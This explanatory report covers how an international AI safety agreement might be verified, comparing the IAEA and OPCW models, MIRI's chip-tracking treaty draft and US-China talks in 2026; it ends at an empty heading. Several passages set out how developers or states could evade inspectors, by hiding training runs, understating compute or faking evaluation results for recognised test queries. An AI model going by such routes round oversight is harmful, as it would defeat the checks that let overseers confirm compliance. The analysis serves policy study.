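# Verifying an international AI safety agreement: inspection bodies and whistleblower protection

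## What an AI safety agreement would ask inspectors to check

An international AI safety agreement would commit states to common rules for the most capable AI systems and to some way of checking that developers everywhere follow them. Developers here are the companies and state laboratories that train highly capable general-purpose AI models. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Governments have verified agreements on nuclear material and chemical weapons for decades, but no international AI safety agreement exists as of December 2026. So far there are proposals, some recent technical research, and a few months of talks between the United States and China.

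Governments would want checks because a country that restrains only itself gains little protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of an AI system that makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A country that takes care with its own systems still faces the same danger from systems built elsewhere, and may have weakened its own industry. So a state may refuse to limit itself at all unless it can see that its rivals are doing the same.

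### How developers make a frontier model

"Frontier model" usually means a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can build. The model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, which software combines with a user's input to produce an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

To make a frontier AI model, developers first buy or rent specialised AI chips, connect them with fast links and house them in data centres with large supplies of power and cooling. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier development was near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips and that projects tended to last several months. That much hardware costs billions of dollars and is hard to assemble at short notice.

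During training, the model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data, and after each batch the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Further rounds teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Engineers measure the computing work, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. If 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of that peak, they perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their speed and the time available can therefore calculate an upper limit on what a site could have trained, without seeing any code. This explains much of the interest in basing rules on compute.

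During and after training, the developer runs evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Its own staff usually start using the model for research and programming before the public hears of it. If the developer releases the model, it can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer can later withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights that others have already downloaded.

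A safety rule could apply when someone buys the chips or builds the data centre, before a training run, at set intervals during it, before internal use, before release, or for as long as the weights exist. The choice strongly affects what inspectors can detect from outside. Construction sites are visible from space, but a decision to let a new model write the company's research code may leave no trace outside the building.

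### Three sample rules

Real negotiators would argue over dozens of provisions. Three will do for comparing the designs:

- The notice rule: no developer starts a training run above an agreed compute threshold without giving notice first.
- The testing rule: no developer releases a model before testing it for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks.
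- The security rule: every developer protects the weights of its frontier models against theft, to an agreed standard.

Under most designs, a domestic agency called the national authority would apply the rules to companies, and an international inspection body created by treaty would check compliance with its own staff. Each party would begin by making a declaration, a formal statement of the relevant sites, equipment and activities. Any relevant work or equipment left out of the declaration is undeclared activity.

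All three rules are hard to write well. A threshold in FLOP becomes outdated as developers learn to get more from each operation. Baker and colleagues avoid fixing a number for a similar reason, which is that today's industrial computing power may be available in consumer hardware in later years. They define "large-scale" as what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months, and add that a practical regime might set the bar higher still. Because the testing rule applies only to release, a developer could run an untested model inside the company indefinitely. A badly chosen rule also gives no protection, even if developers comply with it perfectly. Inspectors might establish beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train, or scored below a set mark on a test, and the model might still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a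 separate unsolved problem, and an inspection body cannot fix a bad rule afterwards.

### From a meter reading to a penalty

People often use "verification" to mean four different activities, which different institutions may carry out: monitoring, verification, judging compliance and enforcement. Suppose a data centre's power meter shows more consumption than its declared jobs would need. Recording the figure is monitoring. In verification, inspectors compare the figure with the operator's records, question the engineers and assess whether the explanation is sound. If doubts remain, a body with authority, probably a governing board of member states, judges whether the party has broken the agreement, and that judgement is partly political. Enforcement is the response to a breach, such as sanctions, a cut in chip supplies or other measures the parties have agreed or are willing to take. The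 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for instance, verifies but leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting apparent breaches to the UN Security Council.

Verification can succeed even if inspectors never catch the forbidden act itself. A state with something to hide may refuse them access. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear practice allows inspectors to presume a violation from such a refusal, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a breach. Inspectors therefore need only enough access that an honest state can show it is complying and a dishonest one has to refuse or lie.

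Some proposed technology would enforce an agreement as well as verify compliance with it. A chip that cannot run unapproved work, for example, does both by making the violation impossible. This would give a good deal of power to whoever controls the approvals, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to consent before any enforcement action.

### Four questions for an inspector

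The same study supplies the framework that organises most of what follows. Its starting point was a scheme that the IAEA uses, which the researchers reworked for AI and checked in 18 interviews with experts. They break the task into four claims that an inspector would need to confirm. Put as questions, they are:

1. Is declared work what the developer says it is? Did the models, and the outputs they produce, really come from the training and use that the developer described?
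2. Do the declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require?
3. Is all the computing in known data centres accounted for?
4. Are there hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that someone could use for a violation?

If the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no, then every large block of computing is known, correctly described and compliant, so the state cannot have used large-scale compute to break the rules.

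A rational cheat will choose the route inspectors are least likely to detect, so the chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four chances of detection. If inspectors would catch nine cheats in ten at known data centres but only one in ten at hidden ones, the regime catches one in ten, and money spent on better meters at the known sites is wasted. Baker and colleagues admit that this rule of thumb has a gap, because a state might split its unaccounted computing between a declared site and a secret one, keeping each part too small to notice.

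The notice rule depends mostly on the accounting and on the search for hidden sites. To evade it, a developer can train a large model in a secret facility, hide the training run among other jobs at a known site, or declare the run but understate its size, perhaps by describing one long run as two unrelated short ones. Inspectors could enforce this rule without knowing anything about biology or hacking, because the finished model's capabilities hardly matter here.

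To verify the testing rule, inspectors would mainly check the properties of declared models. They would need a test that measures the danger, a way to run it without taking a copy of the model, and some assurance that the model they test is the one customers later use. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. Baker and colleagues note that one could have "a perfect evaluations suite but be unable to run it confidentially". Questioning the model through its public website would not be enough, because a dishonest developer might recognise the inspectors' queries and fake the results. Non-public uses, such as cyberattacks, disinformation or unsafe research, would never appear there. Inspectors would also still need to look for hidden data centres, since they cannot test a model they do not know exists.

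The security rule fits the framework worst. It concerns buildings, networks and staff, and Baker and colleagues leave the general cybersecurity of AI companies largely outside their scope. They do say that devices on chips and network links could check security rules inside a computing cluster, and that whistleblower programmes would suit practices that plainly affect most employees' daily work, because many people would notice if the practices did not exist. But the framework is concerned with thousands of chips, and a thief who has the weights may need only a modest number to run them. Developers have more reason to keep this rule than any other, even without an agreement, because none of them wants a rival to steal its product. The typical breach would therefore probably come from laziness or cost-cutting, which is easier to find than planned deception. Inspection also adds a risk, because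 every inspector with access to the place where the weights are kept could help to steal them.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of answering the four questions, three that rely on hardware and three that rely on people. The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The hardware methods could in time give much firmer answers, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats to get round them until there has been substantial further research. They conclude that states "could eventually verify compliance", and "eventually" is an important qualification.

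### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have not yet agreed on a rule that inspectors could check. The United Nations has a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and an expert panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. These bodies discuss and advise, but neither has inspectors. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where the panel released a preliminary report.

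On 23 September the heads of two leading American developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for global cooperation on safety standards at the UN Security Council, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting and secure channels for sharing safety incidents. Amodei said that managing the risks was bigger than any one company. Their proposals fell some way short of asking for inspectors, but still went against American policy. The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, and had spoken of keeping the American lead over China.

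That same week his administration was making a deal with China. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion in that round of trade talks as the two countries' first dialogue on the subject, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then reached an agreement at a summit in Washington, and both governments published its terms on 25 and 26 September. The two texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same. They establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of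 AI (the American text calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term) and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The Chinese text puts the next exchange "in November 2026", the American one "by November 2026".

An incident channel is useful, but it cannot verify compliance because it carries only what a government chooses to report about its own side. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. As things stand, a government that did not report a runaway model would break no published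 obligation.

The agenda for November was more ambitious. On 2 October the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) described what the talks might cover, after talking with people involved on the Chinese side and others. The governments would first need a common grading of risks, including what counts as a "major" risk or a serious loss of control. They would then need to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a party fails to report. That last item was the closest either country's public discussion came to the problem of compliance. On 10 November Bessent added a subject close to the testing rule. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment.

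It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (Reuters, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither account mentions a meeting of the dialogue. On 24 November, a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still listed the round as set for November. It suggested that the two countries next discuss developers' duties before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit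 in Miami.

The two governments also disagree about who should take part. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 28 September that China wants the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance while it keeps talking to the United States. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global rules in Shenzhen. For now, then, the American position leaves room for a bilateral arrangement but very little for a world agency.

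### Five positions

Views on how to inspect AI development fall roughly into five camps. The first wants an international agency modeled on the IAEA, with standing inspectors who check declared sites and materials. The second prefers the model of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which developed around private industry and its need to protect trade secrets. The third would leave inspection to national authorities, with an international body supervising them. The fourth would have the United States and China check each other directly and bring in other countries later. The fifth opposes any international inspectorate, either because they expect it to fail or because they fear its effects if it succeeded.

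This disagreement is partly about values, such as how much power anyone should hold over a general-purpose technology, but a good part of it is about facts. If satellites and chip sales records would expose any large secret data centre, routine visits to declared sites might be enough. Otherwise, inspectors would need the right to go almost anywhere at short notice, which few governments will like. If inspectors cannot test a model without learning how it works, a developer will resist foreign inspectors, whether they work for another government or an international body, and national inspectors become a better option. If engineers would report violations by their own employer or government, and someone could protect them when they did, a modest inspection body might learn of things that monitoring equipment could not detect.

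## The case for an agency on the nuclear model

The best-known proposal for policing AI development across borders is to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said a month later that he favoured an AI agency inspired by it. The idea returned in September 2026, when AFP published *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) just before that month's UN meetings. A day later Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. But the IAEA's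 own head, Rafael Grossi, told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he opposed global control of AI.

One argument for a standing agency is that the same staff watch the same country for years, so they can compare an odd figure in one report with ten earlier reports. Other governments are also more likely to believe an agency than a rival's spies. In early 2003 the United States claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, while IAEA inspectors in the country reported no evidence of it, and the inspectors were right. An agency can also offer its members benefits. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology as well as to police it, and many states accept inspectors partly to get reactors and fuel. An AI agency could offer chips to states that accept inspections.

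### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

Madden, an IAEA safeguards evaluator, defines safeguards in *Viewpoint* as technical measures to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

The state first sets up a national accounting system, tells the IAEA how each plant is designed, and declares what nuclear material it holds. The state and the IAEA then divide each plant into "material balance areas", zones where the operator measures everything that enters or leaves. The operator reports changes through the national authority and takes a full physical inventory, usually once a year. Krawec (2026) writes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the resulting list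 gives the type, quantity, form and exact location of all the material, with any changes since the last report. Inspectors check a sample of the items by weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending small amounts to a laboratory.

They then see whether the books balance. The gap between what should be there and what is there has the name "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

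A hypothetical plant that makes reactor fuel containing plutonium opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 600 kg, ships 580 kg in finished fuel, and counts 217 kg at the end. It should have 220 kg left, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. The gap could have arisen without theft, because plutonium sticks in pipes and filters and every measurement has some error. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 3 kg, or half a per cent of the year's receipts, and inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they set the alarm at 1.645 × 3, or about 4.9 kg. This year's gap is too small to trigger it. A theft of 8 kg would trigger it about 85 per cent of the time.

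The IAEA defines eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the possibility of a state making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The agency also sets a goal for how soon it should detect the loss of that much, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | within one month |
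| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | within one month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | within three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | within one year |

Accounting alone cannot reliably detect theft at very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the standard deviation is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. With the same false-alarm rate, an annual balance would detect the theft of 8 kg only about 6 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. So inspectors also balance the accounts more often and use seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera shows nobody near it, they can rely on last year's measurement. In 2023 the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and verified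 26,000 seals.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had accepted all of this. It was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear site, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it where it should have been.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights, and they found that Iraq had spent years on a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The programme mainly used electromagnets to separate the isotopes, a method inspectors learned of partly through a defector. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had never covered on their routine visits. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash plan to build a bomb from the highly enriched fuel that inspectors were checking. It hoped to finish before anybody could react, and inspections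 every six months left it a good deal of time, but the war stopped the plan.

The IAEA's accounting had worked for the material it covered. Judged by the four questions that Baker and colleagues put to an AI inspector, the agency had good answers about declared sites but had hardly looked for hidden ones. Its agreement with Iraq in principle covered all nuclear material in the country. In practice, routine inspectors stayed at agreed points in declared plants, although the agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere.

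The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997, was the main response. A state that adopts it declares much more: uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, exports of sensitive equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice, which is called "complementary access", to check that the declaration is complete. They can also take swabs that may reveal particles of uranium or plutonium from past work. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*, inspectors made 149 of these visits that year and could enter within 24 hours, sometimes on as little as two hours' notice. The visits were about one in twenty of the year's verifications. Inspectors still can't search the whole country at will, and states can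 decline to adopt the protocol.

The IAEA now judges each state as a whole, in a process called state evaluation. Analysts compare the state's reports with inspectors' findings and other sources, such as satellite images, trade data and tips from other governments. The best result for a state is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The agency draws this conclusion only if it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or work.

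In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Of those states, 137 had both a full safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force. The agency reached the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 of them. For 61 others it could reach that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. In nearly half of the 137 states, inspectors had still not finished answering the question Iraq raised, almost thirty years after the protocol was adopted. An AI agency should expect a similarly slow start, and AI changes much faster than nuclear technology.

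The IAEA's safeguards staff is small for the job. An IAEA publication using 2021 figures counts around 870 people in the safeguards department, including a core of about 275 inspectors who regularly go into the field. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher figure of 350 inspectors. Safeguards receive roughly €150 million a year from the agency's regular budget, plus voluntary contributions from members. One frontier AI data centre costs many times that, so money alone is a poor reason to reject an AI agency of similar size. Finding inspectors who understand frontier training and would work for a UN salary might be harder than funding the agency.

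### A treaty draft with chips in place of uranium

Advocates of applying the nuclear model to AI need something physical to count. An AI system's weights are only a file, so advocates propose counting AI chips instead.

The most detailed attempt to write this as law comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains fifteen draft articles, in November 2025, and a conference version followed in 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) restated the terms in May with the same thresholds. The agreement goes well beyond the three sample rules in the opening section, as it would have states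 halt progress towards superintelligence until they could proceed safely, potentially for decades. Governments with milder aims could still use its mechanisms.

MIRI's earlier treaty draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, was much closer to the IAEA model. It would have created an International Superintelligence Agency open to all parties, each with one vote in an annual conference. A council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected by the conference, would have overseen the agency's technical staff. A majority of the council could have sent inspectors to a suspected site. All members would have funded the agency, with contributions based on the UN's scale.

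The November draft drops most of that. The Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, which also fund the budget. Other countries can join the agreement, and the council can admit new members, but every positive decision needs consensus among its members. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, receives declarations, tests models and proposes changes to the rules. Its director-general serves a four-year term, renewable once, and can tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The two governments' intelligence services take over much of the verification, and the technical body must pass them everything it learns.

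Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of where power lies, and a small council can amend the rules quickly. But the arrangement gives up much of what makes the IAEA attractive. Because the council needs consensus even to approve a challenge inspection, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory, though a veto would raise the other's suspicions. A third country would have to trust two powers that are also the main suspects. The people asking for the strictest limits moved away from a neutral agency within months, which suggests that they thought such an agency would be harder to negotiate than a bargain between the two leading powers.

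The agreement sets low thresholds. A training run below 10²² FLOP needs no permission. Above that, the developer must report its code, data and expected compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing before it starts. The technical body can look at the model during training and order a pause. The agreement bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the limit is 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before it took effect. The invented run in the opening section, at 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is 35 times the 10²⁴ limit. Real models exceeded that limit too, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

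Chip tracking closely follows nuclear accounting. The draft measures hardware in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must go into a declared facility. Parties have 120 days to find and register these chips. They must also update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip stays on the register until inspectors certify its destruction. New chips are monitored from the factory until installation, and countries outside the agreement would ordinarily receive no new chips.

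The limit of 16 is based on a calculation of how long a banned run would take. At low numerical precision, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second, reaching 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A cheat who stayed just under the limit could therefore still complete a banned run, but only slowly.

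Inspectors can even do a material balance. If a data centre starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, ships 500 to another declared site and destroys 300 under supervision, it should have 11,200 left. If inspectors find 11,150, fifty chips are missing, about three times what anyone may hold in one place without monitoring. AI inspectors have an advantage over nuclear ones because chips are whole objects with serial numbers, so the count has no measurement error, provided nobody has swapped in dummies.

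Counting chips does not reveal what they have computed, so the draft adds continuous monitoring of their use. It also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with fewer chips. The research restrictions have no real counterpart in material accounting. To verify them, the draft suggests interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) takes the draft as its model agreement but leaves open exactly which research to ban. It adds that who does the checking affects both security risks and what governments will accept. Judging research is harder than counting the chips in a hall, because two honest inspectors might disagree over whether a paper on training methods breaks the rules.

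Membership is also difficult because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. The IAEA has handled this problem by applying safeguards in Taiwan, which is outside the NPT, through an arrangement that includes the United States. MIRI's draft proposes something similar.

### Borrowing the method before building the agency

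Krawec asks which of the IAEA's working methods would transfer to AI, leaving aside whether the world should have an IAEA for AI. For each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses in state evaluation, Krawec looks for a counterpart in model development and in compute. Krawec rates them on technical difficulty, whether they need several governments to cooperate, who would want them, and how soon they could start.

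The IAEA runs a database that collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts about nuclear activity. It updates twice a day and tags each item by country and facility. Analysts, each responsible for a set of countries, then confirm or discard the entries. Krawec rates a similar database for AI development as highly feasible because researchers could build one from public information without anyone's consent. It could include patent filings and shipments of computing hardware.

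Voluntary reporting gets a middling rating. States send the IAEA extra information under a voluntary scheme, for example on trade in uranium ore concentrate, and some report monthly or quarterly where the rules require only a yearly report. AI developers do something a little like this when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. They could add incident reports and summaries of compute use, but a company can leave out anything it wants to hide.

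The counterpart of the physical inventory listing is a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips and memory to networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports. This is a difficulty for the agency's advocates, because the tool most central to safeguards cannot be used until an agency exists, while the tools that could start soon do not need one. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and nobody has yet tried the tools on a real AI programme.

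Krawec's broader argument is more helpful to the advocates. The IAEA works because it checks separate sources of information against each other. Suppose a country declares four large data centres. Satellite images show a fifth under construction, customs records show 20,000 chips that appear on no register, and a local newspaper reports a new power line to the site. Each might have an innocent explanation, but an analyst who has followed the country for years would know what to ask next. A standing agency is well suited to this work. Krawec suggests starting modestly, with a research initiative on verification inside an existing body such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

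### How far chips resemble nuclear material

AI chips most resemble nuclear material in how few producers they have. Only a few plants in the world enrich uranium or separate plutonium on a large scale, and parts of the chip industry are even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips need. An agency could therefore begin its accounts of chips at a handful of factories, though this advantage may shrink as China develops its own supply chain.

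The largest AI data centres, like nuclear plants, are also hard to hide. MIRI's draft assumes that intelligence services could find one with 100,000 H100s or more from its size and power use, and probably one with 10,000. MIRI is unsure about 1,000 and expects detection to become quite difficult below 100. The draft sets its limit at 16, which it compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. With a limit that low, a worldwide agency would surely have to cover far more sites than the IAEA's 1,300 or so. The nuclear comparison would hold much better if the rule applied only to the largest training runs, as the notice rule might. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within several years, while plutonium remains usable for thousands, so a hidden stock of chips loses its value unless someone keeps adding to it.

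The comparison is weaker once the chips are running. If 8 kg of plutonium is in a sealed store in January and still there in June, nobody has made it into a bomb. But a chip that is in the same rack in both months could have been used for a forbidden training run in between. Radioactive work also tends to leave particles that inspectors can pick up with a swab years later, whereas a computation leaves mainly records, which the operator can delete or forge.

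Models are even less like nuclear material. A material balance works because matter is conserved, so if a thief takes a kilogram, the plant has a kilogram less. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the accounts still balance. An agency can therefore use chip accounting to limit the training of new models, but it can do little about a model that has already leaked or that its developer has published. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to stop training early. Their draft also assumes that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research on their own. That made it less urgent to monitor what existing models were doing, but models have become far more capable since.

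The amount of computing power that inspectors need to monitor also keeps falling. The bomb-making properties of plutonium are fixed, and the IAEA has used the figure of 8 kg for decades. For AI, MIRI's draft relies on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP at the start would need about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, an 81-fold drop, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in nine days instead of two years. The agreement would therefore become less effective each year, even if everyone obeyed it, unless the agency kept lowering its limits to cover smaller computers or governments tried to stop the research that causes the fall. MIRI's draft provides for both if necessary.

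The IAEA's record also comes mostly from states that renounced nuclear weapons. Of the 190 states under safeguards in 2024, 182 had comprehensive agreements. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, including the United States and China, choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection and keep their weapons programmes outside safeguards. Even a state with a comprehensive agreement can keep inspectors out, as Iran was still doing at bombed sites in November 2025 (IAEA, 2025). An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China and inspect the facilities where each hopes to stay ahead, a kind of inspection the IAEA has never carried out in either country.

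## The case for an agency on the chemical weapons model

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already sends inspectors to private factories in both the United States and China. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the convention applies the same ban to every member. These features alone make it an attractive precedent for an AI agreement.

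The chemical industry also resembles the AI industry more closely than the nuclear industry does. Few plants handle weapons-usable nuclear material, and governments own or tightly license most of them. Companies make millions of tonnes of chemicals for medicines, plastics and pesticides, and a few of these chemicals can kill large numbers of people. Chemical inspectors therefore spend much of their time, as AI inspectors would, at ordinary businesses that have done nothing wrong and have trade secrets to protect.

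Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a new AI inspectorate with institutions modelled on the OPCW's, especially in how they involve industry. They drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, and treaties between two states only 5 per cent. Their explanation is that hundreds of states cannot easily organise inspections of one another, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. These figures show what negotiators chose, which is only weak evidence of what works.

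### Banning purposes and listing chemicals

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* counts every toxic chemical as a weapon, along with every precursor (an ingredient for making one), unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is legal at a waterworks but counts as a weapon in an artillery shell. Because the definition doesn't rely on a list of chemicals, the ban also covers toxic chemicals that haven't been invented yet.

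Inspectors can't look for every toxic chemical, so the convention has three lists, called schedules, to focus their work. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a high potential for use as weapons and little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 chemicals are dangerous but have some commercial use. One of them, thiodiglycol, is used in inks and dyes and can be turned into mustard gas in a single step. Schedule 3 chemicals may be made in huge quantities. They include phosgene, a choking gas used in the First World War and now used to make plastics. The convention also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

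| Chemicals at the site | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

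Any threshold in FLOP becomes outdated, which is a problem for the notice rule. Combining a broad ban with a narrow list would help. An AI treaty could forbid certain purposes at any scale and use compute thresholds only to decide which data centres inspectors visit. An outdated threshold would then weaken the inspections without making the forbidden conduct legal.

A ban on purposes does not cover dangerous capabilities that a developer did not intend to create. A company that makes nerve agent generally knows it is doing so, but an AI developer may train a model to write software and discover afterwards that it is also very good at breaking into networks. A treaty would therefore still need something like the testing rule.

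Andersson Sundén and colleagues object that chemicals are simpler to inspect. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector therefore has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while a chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present. This difference holds for Schedule 1 chemicals but much less for phosgene or thiodiglycol, where inspectors must also ask what the plant is making the chemical for. They can compare quantities, equipment and records with the declared use. AI inspectors could do the same with chips and training records, but that would not tell them what the finished model can do.

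Governments can update the schedules fairly quickly by treaty standards. Once the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change, it passes unless a member objects within 90 days, and it normally takes effect 180 days after that. But members first added chemicals to the schedules in June 2020, more than two years after attackers in England used one of the nerve agents known as Novichoks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. To keep its inspectors from always working from an old list, an AI agency would need to let its technical staff change the list, subject to a later vote by governments.

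### Routine inspections and the national authority

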